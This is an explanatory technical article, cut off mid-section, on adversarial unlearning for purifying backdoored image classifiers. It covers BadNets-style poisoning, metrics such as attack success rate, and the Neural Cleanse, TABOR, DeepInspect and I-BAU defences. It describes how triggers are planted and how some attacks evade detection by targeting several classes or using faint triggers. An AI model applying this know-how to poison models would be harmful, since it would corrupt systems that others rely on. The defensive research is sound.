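# Adversarial unlearning for removing backdoors from image classifiers

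## Backdoored classifiers, what the defender has, and how removal is measured

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label, such as "cat", "lorry" or "stop sign", from a fixed list. Its behaviour depends on many numerical weights, which training adjusts until the network's labels match those on a large collection of example images. Someone who can tamper with the examples or the training can therefore teach the network a second rule alongside the intended one.

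A backdoored classifier predicts normally on ordinary images, but when an image contains a particular pattern or transformation (the trigger), it outputs a class that the attacker chose in advance (the target class). Adversarial unlearning is a family of methods for removing the backdoor after training. The defender searches for changes to the input that have the trigger's effect, then trains the model further on images changed in that way, with their true labels, until the changes no longer have that effect. The resulting model is called a purified model.

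### How a backdoor gets in

The standard example comes from *BadNets*, by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017). They used a network that finds traffic signs in photographs and classifies them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. From a dataset of 8,612 American images, they copied some of the stop-sign pictures, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each sign, relabelled the copies as speed limits, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. The trained network classified 90.3% of stickered stop signs as speed limits. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it on it, and the network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

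On clean images the same network had an average accuracy of 89.3%, against 90.0% for one trained honestly. That small gap is why ordinary testing misses a backdoor: a user who checks the model on held-out pictures has only pictures without the sticker. (The average does hide something. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a user would need an honest twin of the network to notice.)

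*BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that implements 20 attacks and 32 defences on common code, separates attackers who can only add images to a dataset from those who also control training and can therefore shape the trigger and the weights together. Anyone who trains a model for others or uploads one for them to use has this control. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) considers the upload case, in which practitioners download a pre-trained model from a platform such as Hugging Face and adapt it to their own task.

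Adapting a backdoored model to a new task does not reliably remove the backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and retrained its final layers on clean Swedish signs. The new classifier's accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish images and 61.6% on images with the trigger. A Swedish classifier derived from an American network without a backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%.

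### The defender's position

The defender holds the weights of the suspect model and a small clean set, meaning correctly labelled images that nobody has tampered with. The defender has no sample of the trigger and does not know the target class. Zhu and colleagues give every defence they test a clean set equal to 5% of the training data. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, used 5,000 images in their main experiments on a dataset of small photographs, and went down to 100 in one test. They write the goal as

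$$f_{\theta^*}(x+\delta) = f_{\theta^*}(x),$$

where $f_{\theta^*}$ is the purified model, $x$ an image and $\delta$ the trigger: adding the trigger should leave the output as it was. Not everyone keeps the defender quite so ignorant. Zhu and colleagues test one version of their own defence that needs the target class as an input and another that does without it.

Retraining from scratch would remove the backdoor if the defender had enough trustworthy data. Both teams assume that the clean set is far too small for this, and the original training data, if the defender could get it, may be what introduced the backdoor. The other usual argument against retraining is the computation it takes. Gu and colleagues estimate that training a deep network takes weeks on many processors, which is why people download models instead. That argument is weak for networks as small as those in most backdoor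 experiments, so the case against retraining them rests on the shortage of trustworthy data.

Fine-tuning, which continues training the downloaded model on the unaltered clean set, takes less computation, but Wu and colleagues found that it can leave the backdoor in place. When 5% of the training images were poisoned, one of their backdoored models already classified 99% of the clean set correctly, and the backdoor remained after fine-tuning. When 10% were poisoned, the model started at 92% on the clean set, and fine-tuning weakened the backdoor much more. They suggest this may be because training changes weights in response to errors, so a model that makes almost none changes very little. This explanation is consistent with how adversarial unlearning differs from fine-tuning, since it alters the clean images to make the model misclassify them, so that training has errors to correct.

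### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two percentages measure how well a removal worked. Clean accuracy (CA) is the share of untampered test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from non-target classes that the model classifies as the target class.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 in each of ten classes, and the target class is "aeroplane". The backdoored model labels 9,100 of the clean images correctly, so its CA is 91%. To measure ASR, the tester sets aside the 1,000 aeroplanes and adds the trigger to the other 9,000 images. The model labels 8,910 of these "aeroplane", so its ASR is 99%. After a defence, the purified model labels 8,700 clean images correctly (CA 87%) and 180 of the 9,000 triggered images "aeroplane" (ASR 2%). The defence has reduced ASR by 97 percentage points and CA by four.

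The tester excludes aeroplanes because a triggered aeroplane that the model labels "aeroplane" is a correct answer. If the tester included them, a flawless model with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10% (1,000 out of 10,000). Some definitions don't mention this exclusion. For example, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, counts all test samples stamped with the trigger.

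An ASR of 10% can also occur without a backdoor if the model guesses at random among ten classes, because it then sends a tenth of all images to the target, with or without the trigger. Zeng and colleagues use this random-guessing rate as their yardstick, 10% for ten classes and 2.3% for a dataset with 43, and treat an ASR close to it as comparable with the best competing defence. This standard is lenient, since a model that is right on 90% of triggered images and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong classes would send only about 1.1% of triggered images to the target. An ASR of 10% with the target class excluded is therefore not enough alone to tell whether the backdoor is gone and the trigger merely confuses the model, or a remnant of the backdoor still steers some images.

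Wu and colleagues report a third figure, robust accuracy, which is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to their true class. In the example, 8,820 of the 9,000 triggered images are no longer labelled as aeroplanes. If the model labels 7,650 of the 9,000 correctly, robust accuracy is 85%. Another 2% are still labelled as aeroplanes, and the remaining 13% are assigned to some other wrong class. Across the benchmark, this last share tended to grow with the number of classes, which makes sense because more classes mean more possible wrong labels.

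A low ASR is also worthless if the defence has wrecked the classifier. In one of Zeng and colleagues' comparisons, a defence that adds noise during training brought ASR down to 13.72%, with a clean accuracy of 11.68%. The model was close to guessing on everything. Wu and colleagues fold the two measures into one score, the defence effectiveness rate:

$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0,\Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0,\Delta_{\text{CA}}) + 1}{2}$$

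Each $\Delta$ is the drop from before the defence to after it, as a fraction. The aeroplane example scores $(0.97 - 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.965$. If the defence had reduced the same model to guessing, with clean accuracy and attack success both at 10%, the score would be 0.54, hardly better than the 0.5 for doing nothing. The formula gives a point of clean accuracy the same weight as a point of attack success. This is a convention, and a user who depends on the classifier every day and rarely faces attackers might well choose different weights.

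All these figures describe the purified model as the defender leaves it. R-ASR and Q-ASR measure attack success after someone has tried to restore the backdoor, through brief retraining for R-ASR and through queries alone for Q-ASR.

### The attacks and the datasets

Eight attacks recur in tests of unlearning. The grouping in the last column is that of Zhu and colleagues.

| Attack | What the trigger looks like | Group |
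|---|---|---|
| BadNets | a small solid patch, such as a white square | patch-based |
| Blended | a second picture, such as Hello Kitty, mixed faintly into the whole image | patch-based |
| WaNet | a slight, smooth warping of the image | invisible |
| Refool | a faint reflection, as if the camera had looked through glass | invisible |
| IAD | a visible pattern that differs from image to image | sample-specific |
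| ISSBA | invisible noise that differs from image to image | sample-specific |
| SIG | a faint signal laid over the whole image | clean-label |
| Narcissus | faint noise spread over the whole image | clean-label |

"Clean-label" means that the attacker leaves the labels of the tampered training images correct, so checking labels against pictures reveals nothing wrong. The groupings are approximate. Wu and colleagues, for instance, count Blended among the invisible triggers because it covers the whole image faintly. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) describes WaNet's trigger as a warping field. Unlike the other triggers, it moves the picture's content, so it cannot be written as $x+\delta$ with one fixed $\delta$. Refool, SIG and Narcissus are the hardest to defend against because they are entangled attacks, whose features overlap with those the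 model uses for ordinary classification.

Most of the experiments use three public datasets:

- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels.
- GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has 39,209 training and 12,630 test images in 43 classes.
- Tiny-ImageNet has 100,000 training and 10,000 test images of everyday objects and animals in 200 classes, at 64 by 64 pixels, which Zhu and colleagues shrink to 32 by 32.

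A 5% clean set contains 250 images per class on CIFAR-10, about 46 on average on GTSRB and only 25 on Tiny-ImageNet. Normal clean accuracy also varies by dataset. With ordinary training and no attack, one standard network in Wu and colleagues' benchmark reached 93.65% on CIFAR-10, 98.11% on GTSRB and 57.81% on Tiny-ImageNet. A purified model at 57% would therefore have lost little accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet but a great deal on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB.

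### Triggers and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually too slight for a person to notice, that someone computes to make an already trained model misclassify that input. Formally, it is a $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$ and $f_\theta(x+\delta) \neq y$, where $y$ is the true label, $\|\delta\|$ is the size of the change and $\varepsilon$ is the maximum size allowed. Perturbations exploit weaknesses that even honestly trained networks have, and Gu and colleagues describe these inputs as "bugs in non-malicious models". A trigger instead exploits a weakness that an attacker put in the model.

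Gu and colleagues trained a network to give a random wrong label to any traffic sign with a yellow square sticker. Its accuracy fell from 86.4% on clean images to 1.3% on images with the sticker. For a network without the backdoor, the sticker lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0%, a loss one would expect from covering part of a sign.

*Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024) uses adversarial perturbations as backdoor triggers. The experiment computed perturbations on four networks, changing each pixel value by at most 8 steps out of 255, and applied them to two classifiers. On a clean classifier, they produced the attacker's label for 41% to 76% of images, depending on which network they came from. On a classifier whose training data included 1% of images poisoned with such perturbations, the range was 82% to 97%. Poisoning made the perturbations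 much more reliable, but they often worked on the clean classifier too, so a perturbation that works well is poor evidence of a backdoor.

Zeng and colleagues distinguish triggers from adversarial perturbations by whether they work on every image they are added to or are specific to one image. This distinction fits BadNets and Blended well, but the triggers in IAD and ISSBA differ from image to image, and a single universal perturbation can fool a network with no backdoor on many images. Whether an attacker planted the pattern is a safer criterion, but the defender cannot observe that. A search for harmful changes to the input may return the planted trigger or an ordinary weakness, and training against the ordinary weakness can reduce clean accuracy without removing the backdoor.

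## Recovering a trigger class by class and training against it: Neural Cleanse and its successors

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) uses size to tell a planted trigger from an ordinary weakness of the model. A planted trigger works on any image, and the attacker keeps it small to avoid notice. Making a classifier without a backdoor label every picture "aeroplane" usually takes a much larger change, because the change must outweigh whatever the picture shows. If one class needs a far smaller change than the rest, it is probably the attacker's target class.

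Write $\delta_{\forall\to i}$ for the size of the smallest change that sends every image to class $i$, and $|T_t|$ for the size of a trigger planted for class $t$. The assumption is then

$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \le |T_t| \ll \min_{i\neq t}\delta_{\forall\to i}.$$

The left-hand inequality is true by definition, since a trigger that works on every image is one of the changes that send every image to $t$. The right-hand inequality is an assumption about attackers and classifiers, and it does not hold in many of the failures that later researchers found.

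### The search for one class

Neural Cleanse describes a candidate trigger with two arrays. The pattern $\Delta$ holds a colour for every pixel, and the mask $m$ holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The stamped image is

$$x'_{i,j,c} = (1-m_{i,j})\,x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\,\Delta_{i,j,c},$$

where $i$ and $j$ are the row and column and $c$ is the colour channel. A mask value of 1 puts the pattern's colour in place of the image's, 0 leaves the image alone, and 0.2 mixes in a fifth of the pattern. A BadNets square has a mask of 1 in one corner and 0 elsewhere. The search allows values in between because gradient descent, which improves a solution by small steps, cannot jump from 0 to 1.

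To test class $y_t$, the defender keeps the model's weights fixed and solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\in X}\big[\ell(y_t, f(x'))\big] + \lambda\,|m|,$$

where $X$ is the clean set and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, a loss that is small when the model gives $y_t$ a high probability. The penalty $|m|$ is the L1 norm of the mask, the sum of its values, which for a mask of zeros and ones is the number of pixels replaced. The weight $\lambda$ trades one term against the other, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the candidate still sends more than 99% of clean images to $y_t$. They then run the same search for every other class.

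This procedure is the basic form of trigger inversion, and researchers still use it as a standard check. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which attacks pretrained image encoders, ran it for 300 steps per class and added a small penalty on ragged masks.

Wang and colleagues compared the recovered triggers with the planted ones on six backdoored models. Four had BadNets-style white squares. For these, the search recovered triggers in the right place but somewhat too small, because the optimisation prunes any pixel that isn't needed to activate the backdoor. On GTSRB, the planted square had 16 pixels and the recovered trigger had a mask norm of 14.71. On PubFig, a dataset of 65 people's faces, the planted square had 576 pixels and the recovered trigger had a mask norm of 171.

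The other two models came from the Trojan Attack, in which the attacker designs the trigger to strongly excite particular neurons. The planted triggers covered about 3,500 pixels, while the recovered ones had norms of 311 and 574, looked different, and appeared in a different part of the image. Even so, every recovered trigger on all six models had an ASR above 97.5%. The search therefore finds a trigger that activates the backdoor, but not necessarily the one the attacker planted.

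### The outlier test

The defender now has one mask norm per class and must decide whether any is suspiciously small. Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the norms' absolute distances from their median. A class's anomaly index is its norm's distance from the median divided by 1.4826 times the MAD. The factor of 1.4826 makes the denominator an estimate of the standard deviation when the norms follow a normal distribution. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index exceeds 2 and its norm is below the median.

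Suppose the ten norms are 100, 95, 110, 105, 98, 102, 97, 108, 103 and 20. The median is 101. The distances from it are 1, 6, 9, 4, 3, 1, 4, 7, 2 and 81, and their median is 4. The denominator is $1.4826\times 4 = 5.93$, so the last class has an index of $81/5.93 = 13.7$. The next smallest norm, 95, has an index of about 1. A test using the mean and standard deviation would have put the last class just under 3 standard deviations out, because the outlier inflates the standard deviation, whereas it barely changes the median.

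That resistance holds only while most classes are clean. If the attacker targets seven of the ten classes, with norms 18, 20, 21, 19, 22, 20 and 23, and the other three have norms 100, 95 and 105, the median becomes 21.5, the MAD 2 and the denominator 2.97. The smallest norm, 18, has an index of only 1.18, so the test flags none of the seven. The three clean classes have indices of about 25 to 28, but the test ignores norms above the median, so it passes the model.

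In practice, the test failed well before half the classes were targets. With a separate trigger for each target, Wang and colleagues could detect at most 3 target classes out of 10 on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and 24 out of 65 on PubFig. On GTSRB, detection became unreliable beyond 8 out of 43. The norms of clean classes presumably vary more in real models than in the example above, so fewer targets are enough to hide the gap.

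The original results were good for backdoors with a single target class. All six backdoored models had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts all stayed below 2. However, the test also flagged 23 clean classes in a face recogniser with 1,283 classes. If the norms were normally distributed, about 2.3% of clean classes, or 29 in this model, would fall far enough below the median to be flagged, so 23 is not very surprising. The clean version of the same model had far fewer flagged classes than that, so the norms can't be very close to normal, and the threshold of 2 is only a rough guide. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) found that the test sometimes produced very high false-positive rates.

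### Training against the recovered trigger

To repair the model, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on an untampered 10% of the original training data, after stamping the recovered trigger on a fifth of those images and leaving their labels correct. For PubFig, which is small, they used the whole training set. This is the simplest form of adversarial unlearning, because the defender finds one perturbation once and then trains the model against it.

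| Model | CA before | ASR before | CA after | ASR after | ASR after fine-tuning on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, BadNets | 98.54% | 99.90% | 97.69% | 0.57% | 93.37% |
| GTSRB, BadNets | 96.51% | 97.40% | 92.91% | 0.14% | 95.69% |
| YouTube Face, BadNets | 97.50% | 97.20% | 97.90% | 6.70% | 95.10% |
| PubFig, BadNets | 95.69% | 97.03% | 97.38% | 6.09% | 93.30% |
| Face model, Trojan square | 70.80% | 99.90% | 79.20% | 3.70% | 10.91% |
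| Face model, Trojan watermark | 71.40% | 97.60% | 78.80% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The last column shows the control, fine-tuning without the trigger. It left ASR above 93% on the four BadNets models, so nearly all of the reduction there came from the stamped images. On the Trojan models, ordinary fine-tuning was almost enough, so those results are little evidence about the method. Stamping the attacker's own trigger instead of the recovered one lowered the final ASR a little further on most models, to 0% on YouTube Face and 1.41% on PubFig, so the imperfect recovery left ASR a few percentage points higher.

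Unlearning also tolerates a poor match between the recovered and planted triggers better than pruning does. Wang and colleagues pruned models by switching off the neurons that responded most to the recovered trigger. On GTSRB, switching off 30% of the neurons in one layer brought ASR close to zero and lowered clean accuracy by 5 points. On the Trojan square model, the same method cut the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1% but left the planted trigger's at 87.3%, so a defender who could see only the recovered trigger would have thought the repair had largely worked.

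One round of search and repair is not always enough. Wang and colleagues planted nine triggers for one class, each a white square in a different position. At first, each round removed only one trigger, but after three rounds all nine had an attack success rate below 5%.

The repair can also work without the outlier test. In a GTSRB model with a backdoor for each of its 43 classes, the test was useless, but the individual searches still recovered the right triggers, and training against all of them cut the average ASR to 2.83%. On the two models where the test had raised false alarms, patching the wrongly flagged classes lowered accuracy by less than 1%. If needless patches reduce accuracy that little, the defender may not have to know which class is the target.

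### A backdoor answers to many triggers

Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, explained why a recovered trigger can differ so much from the planted one. They planted a three-by-three-pixel trigger in a CIFAR-10 model and ran the search repeatedly from different random starting points. The recovered triggers formed a continuous region in the space of possible patches, and many had a higher ASR than the original. The model had generalised during training from one trigger to a family of them. After an attack with a chequerboard patch, for instance, the model also responded to the same patch with black and white swapped, and to some patterns in between. A defender who trains against only one trigger in this family may leave the attacker's own trigger working.

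They therefore recover the family. A small generator network $G$ turns random noise $z$ into triggers, and the defender trains it to minimise

$$\max\big(0,\ \beta - F(G(z))\big) - \alpha\,\hat{I}.$$

$F$ is the average probability that the backdoored model assigns to the target class when images carry the generated trigger. The first term is zero for any trigger whose $F$ reaches the threshold $\beta$, so raising $F$ further does not lower the loss. $\hat I$ estimates how varied the generator's output is, and subtracting it makes the loss lower for more varied output. Together the terms train the generator to cover all the triggers that reach the threshold, whereas minimizing the Neural Cleanse loss produces only one. To repair the model, the defender draws new triggers from the generator at every training step.

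Qiao and colleagues tested this on 51 black-and-white patches, which cover all 512 possible three-by-three patterns if rotations, reflections and colour swaps of a pattern count as the same. With $\beta = 0.9$, the planted trigger's ASR fell from at least 92.3% to between 1.2% and 5.9%. Repair with a single recovered trigger left an ASR between 2.4% and 51.4%, depending on the patch and the run. The average ASR was 2.4% after training on the planted trigger itself and 3.4% after training with the generator.

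The defender's task was made easier by knowing the size of the trigger and having 8,000 clean images. The single-trigger baseline was a simplified Neural Cleanse, which optimised the pixels of a three-by-three patch with no mask. But both methods had the same advantages, so the difference in reliability is good evidence that recovering only one trigger can be insufficient.

### Searching with fewer clean images, or none

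*DeepInspect*, by Chen, Fu and colleagues, also uses a generator but does not require a clean set. It first synthesises a substitute set by model inversion. For each class, it starts from an arbitrary input and adjusts the pixels until the suspect model assigns that class with high confidence. It then trains one generator $G(z,t)$ to produce a trigger for any class $t$ given as input, so a single training run replaces the separate searches. The generator's loss rewards triggers that make the model output $t$ and penalises an L1 norm above a set limit. *DeepInspect* then applies a variant of the outlier test above, computing the MAD only from norms below the median.

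Training on the synthetic images, 15% of them stamped with generated triggers, lowered ASR on five models from at least 97.4% to between 7.4% and 9.7%, with clean accuracy staying within about a point of its original value. With real clean images, ASR fell to about 3%. Two of the five were the Trojan face models in the table above, for which Wang and colleagues had reached 3.70% and 0% with real data, so training without a clean set left ASR higher.

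Chen and colleagues also report that DeepInspect detects backdoors that Neural Cleanse misses. On MNIST, they let one trigger send images to a random member of a set of three, five or seven target classes. Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all three cases. DeepInspect missed it only when seven of the ten classes were targeted, which is hard for any test based on the median. However, they ran both methods on the synthetic images, which Wang and colleagues had not designed Neural Cleanse to use. When both methods had clean data, Chen and colleagues found their detection comparable.

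Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, cut the clean set to one picture. Ordinary gradient descent on one picture fails because the easiest way to change the label is a sprinkling of adversarial noise that looks like nothing in particular. Their method, SmoothInv, makes that route unavailable. It replaces the suspect model $F$ with an average over 40 noisy copies of the input,

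$$G(x) = \frac{1}{40}\sum_{i=1}^{40} F(x+\eta_i),$$

where each $\eta_i$ is fresh random noise. (A variant cleans up each noisy copy with a denoising network first.) Slight perturbations are lost in the noise, while a planted patch is strong enough to survive it. Sun and Kolter checked that the backdoor still worked in the averaged model over a reasonable range of noise levels. They then search for a change $p$, of at most a fixed size, that maximises the averaged model's probability for the suspected class. There is no mask and no penalty to balance, and 400 steps are enough. On backdoored ImageNet classifiers the recovered triggers had an ASR close to 100%.

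Because every class gets the same size limit, the size of the recovered change no longer identifies the target class. Sun and Kolter instead add each class's recovered change to other clean images. The change for the true target class works on most of them, while changes for other classes hardly work at all. This test needs a few more images, so one image is enough to recover a trigger but not to identify the target class. Sun and Kolter considered only patch triggers.

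### Telling a trigger from an ordinary weakness

The size test can fail because it assumes that ordinary weaknesses are large, and some are small. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows Neural Cleanse recovering near-perfect "triggers" for unpoisoned classes. For one CIFAR-10 model, the recovered pattern looked like an aeroplane, and stamping it on a picture made the model output "aeroplane". The model had correctly learned to associate that shape with the class.

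Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, looked at many such false triggers on a traffic-sign model. Some were scattered specks and others were very large. Some were compact but covered the sign itself, so that the model could no longer see what it was classifying. TABOR adds four penalties to the search:

- one on the size of the mask, and on any pattern left outside it;
- one on scatter, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels;
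- one that is high if the model gets the image wrong after the masked region has been blanked out, which catches triggers that cover the object;
- one that is high if the trigger alone, on an empty background, does not produce the target class, which trims pixels that contribute nothing.

TABOR also replaces the L1 norm in the outlier test with a score that combines the trigger's area, its scatter, its success rate, and the results of the last two checks.

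TABOR's recovered triggers matched the planted ones more closely than Neural Cleanse's did. For an eight-by-eight white square in the bottom right corner of GTSRB images, 58% of the area recovered by Neural Cleanse lay inside the true trigger, against 95% for TABOR. For a 100-by-100 square on larger ImageNet photographs, the Neural Cleanse mask missed the trigger altogether. Guo and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse often failed even to report a backdoor, including on GTSRB with squares of sizes for which Wang and colleagues had reported success. One possible reason is the weight $\lambda$, which Sun and Kolter describe as hard to set without expertise or a careful search. TABOR has six such weights and adjusts them automatically, but its accuracy depends on the extra assumption that the trigger is a simple shape in a corner, and an attacker who knows this can put the trigger elsewhere.

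In *UMA*, Zhao, Li and Chen (2024) make the model forget a class before searching for its trigger, reasoning that ordinary weaknesses draw on what the model knows about that class. For class $k$, they fine-tune a copy of the model until its score for $k$ on clean pictures of $k$ is no higher than its average score for $k$ on everything else. Two further loss terms keep its behaviour on the other classes steady, and the first 40% to 50% of the layers are frozen to protect any backdoor. They then run the mask-and-pattern search on the altered copy. If the model has forgotten the aeroplane class, an aeroplane-shaped patch should no longer produce "aeroplane", but a planted square still should. Finally, they test each recovered trigger on a roughly retrained clean model and discard those that also work there.

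UMA reached an average AUC of 91% on 1,700 models, 1,000 of them backdoored. AUC is the chance that a random backdoored model receives a more suspicious score than a random clean one, so guessing would give 50%. Four earlier scanners, including Neural Cleanse, averaged 59.1%. The attacks included several designed to evade detection, so this low average reflects how the scanners perform on newer attacks more than on simple patches. UMA depends on removing the class while keeping the backdoor, which should be hardest for entangled attacks, where the class and the backdoor share features.

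### Triggers that no small mask can describe

The L1 penalty favours triggers that change a few pixels completely. A pattern mixed into all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image at a strength of only 0.1 has a mask norm of 102, slightly more than a solid ten-by-ten square. A faint image-wide trigger such as Blended therefore has a large norm, and its target class doesn't stand out from the others. Wang and colleagues found that on GTSRB, the target class also stopped standing out when the trigger was a solid square larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that its barely visible triggers kept the anomaly index below 2 on CIFAR-10.

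*Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) ran a search for every pair of source and target class. The search detected every backdoored pair except under WaNet and under one BadNets variant in which every class has its own target. For WaNet, a warping attack, the recovered triggers were small for both backdoored and clean pairs, so an outlier test could not tell them apart. Image-specific triggers such as IAD and ISSBA break the search's assumption that a single $m$ and $\Delta$ are stamped on every image. The search may still find a fixed pattern that activates the backdoor, as it did for the Trojan models, but training against that pattern is not guaranteed to disable the attacker's trigger.

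Some later methods search for triggers using the model's internal activations, the numbers its layers compute on the way to a label, rather than the trigger's size in pixels. *UNICORN* (2023) observes that a working trigger pushes some activations to particular values whatever the picture shows, and it restricts the search to triggers that do this.

BTI-DBF, by Xu and colleagues (2024), separates the activations before it searches. As *BAN* (2024) describes the method, it learns a mask $m$ over the model's internal features $g(x)$ by solving

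$$\min_{m}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_L(g(x)\odot m),\,y\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(f_L(g(x)\odot(1-m)),\,y\big),$$

where $f_L$ is the final layer, $y$ the true label and $\odot$ multiplies element by element. Features inside the mask should suffice to classify clean images correctly, and features outside it should be useless for that, which makes them candidates for the backdoor. The method then looks for a change to the image that leaves the first group nearly as it was and moves the second as far as possible. Neither step requires the trigger to be small or solid, or the defender to guess a target class.

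BAN points out that nothing in the objective limits the mask's size, so the mask can grow to include every feature, which leaves the second group empty and nothing to search for. BAN replaces the separation step with its own version and reports that this fixes the problem. *REFINE* (2025) ran BTI-DBF on two CIFAR-10 models and found that it recovered the BadNets trigger well but returned something quite different from the Blended trigger. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports a similar failure with another dense, image-wide trigger. REFINE concludes that a defence shouldn't depend on inversion, because training on a wrong trigger may damage ordinary features and leave the backdoor intact. That may be too pessimistic for unlearning, since a mismatched trigger worked well on the Trojan models, although fine-tuning alone nearly repaired those models.

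### The cost of one search per class

On the face recogniser with 1,283 classes, each Neural Cleanse search took 14.6 seconds on average, and scanning every class took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. For the Trojan face models, with 2,622 classes, a full scan could take 17 days. Wang and colleagues found that the ranking of classes by mask norm settles after about ten steps, so they ran only those steps for every class, then full searches for the 100 most suspicious classes and another 100 chosen at random. This cut the scan from 5.2 hours to 1.3 and still identified the target class.

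Replacing the separate searches with one generator saves time only when there are many classes. In Chen and colleagues' timings, Neural Cleanse was 1.7 times as fast as DeepInspect with 10 classes and 1.2 times as fast with 43, but DeepInspect was 5.3 times as fast with 1,000 classes and 9.7 times as fast with 2,622. UMA instead adds computation for every class, because it fine-tunes a separate copy of the model before each search.

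The number of searches rises much faster if the trigger works only on images from certain classes, because the defender must then search every pair of source and target classes. CIFAR-10 requires 90 searches, GTSRB 1,806, and Tiny-ImageNet, with its 200 classes, 39,800. Wang and colleagues detected and repaired one such backdoor on MNIST. They suggested a divide-and-conquer scheme for larger problems but did not test it.

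Even when the defender skips the outlier test, as in the GTSRB model with 43 backdoors, they still have to search every class for a trigger before the repair begins. The recovered triggers then stay fixed while the model's weights change, even though the nine-square experiment shows that a repaired model can still respond to other triggers.

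## Trigger search and repair as one min-max problem: I-BAU

Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (I-BAU), by Zeng and colleagues, searches for a new perturbation before each weight update. It also replaces the separate search for each class with a single search that needs no target class. Both changes come from writing the search and the repair as one optimisation problem.

### The objective

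The defender looks for weights $\theta^*$ that solve

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le C} H(\delta,\theta),\qquad H(\delta,\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the clean images, $y_i$ their true labels, $\ell$ the cross-entropy loss and $C$ a limit on the size of the perturbation. The maximisation is the inner problem. With the weights fixed, the defender looks for the $\delta$ that gives the highest average loss when added unchanged to every clean image. The minimisation is the outer problem, in which the defender adjusts the weights to make that highest loss as low as possible.

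Adversarial training, the usual way to make a network robust to adversarial perturbations, has the same min-max form but computes a separate $\delta_i$ for each image. Zeng and colleagues use one universal perturbation because a trigger such as a BadNets square works on any image. A later unlearning method uses a separate perturbation for each image, as adversarial training does.

Neural Cleanse lowers the loss for a suspected target class, so the defender has to repeat the search for every class. I-BAU raises the loss for the true label, which the defender already knows. Suppose a model gives the true label of a clean image a probability of 0.9, which is a loss of about 0.1. If the trigger makes the model give "aeroplane" a probability of 0.99 instead, the true label gets at most 0.01, and the loss is at least 4.6. A perturbation that does this to nine images in ten raises the average loss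 from about 0.1 to more than 4, whichever class the attacker chose. The same search covers all-to-all attacks, which have no single target class because the trigger moves every image to the next class on the list.

The drawback is that the search does not favour perturbations that send every image to one class. A perturbation that made the model classify aeroplanes as ships and ships as lorries, with the same confidence, would score as high as the trigger, even if it exploited only an ordinary weakness.

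Zeng and colleagues describe Neural Cleanse, DeepInspect and TABOR as special cases of their formulation that solve the inner and outer problems separately. The fit is loose, since Neural Cleanse uses the target-class loss and a mask with a penalty instead of I-BAU's size limit. But Neural Cleanse has the same structure, because it solves an inner problem once for each class and then an outer problem with those solutions held fixed.

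"Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient" also presents the objective as a measure of robustness. If the highest loss is close to zero, no perturbation within the limit changes the label of any clean image. This holds only if the search has found the highest loss. A low loss after a poor search may just mean that the search missed the trigger.

In the main experiments, the limit $C$ is 10, measured by the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes), with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 by 32 pixels in three colours), so the defender could change every one of them by 0.18. This limit is much larger than the usual one for an imperceptible perturbation, 8/255 per value, which corresponds to a norm of at most 1.7. Zeng and colleagues tried limits of 0.5, 5, 10 and 20 on a GTSRB model whose trigger had a norm of 8.7,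 and also a search with no limit beyond the valid range of pixel values. The defence worked when the limit exceeded the trigger's norm, and clean accuracy hardly depended on the limit. They recommend a large limit, which makes sense for a defender who doesn't know the size of the trigger.

### Why plain alternation was unstable

An obvious way to solve a min-max problem is to alternate between finding a harmful $\delta$ and updating the weights as if that $\delta$ were a constant. Zeng and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor, using an off-the-shelf algorithm for universal perturbations. Over 20 runs, the ASR varied widely between runs and fell slowly and erratically within a run.

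The first of their two reasons is that the off-the-shelf algorithm adds together perturbations computed separately for each image, which can then cancel out. If one image needs a brighter corner to be misclassified and another needs a darker one, adding the two changes may leave both correctly classified.

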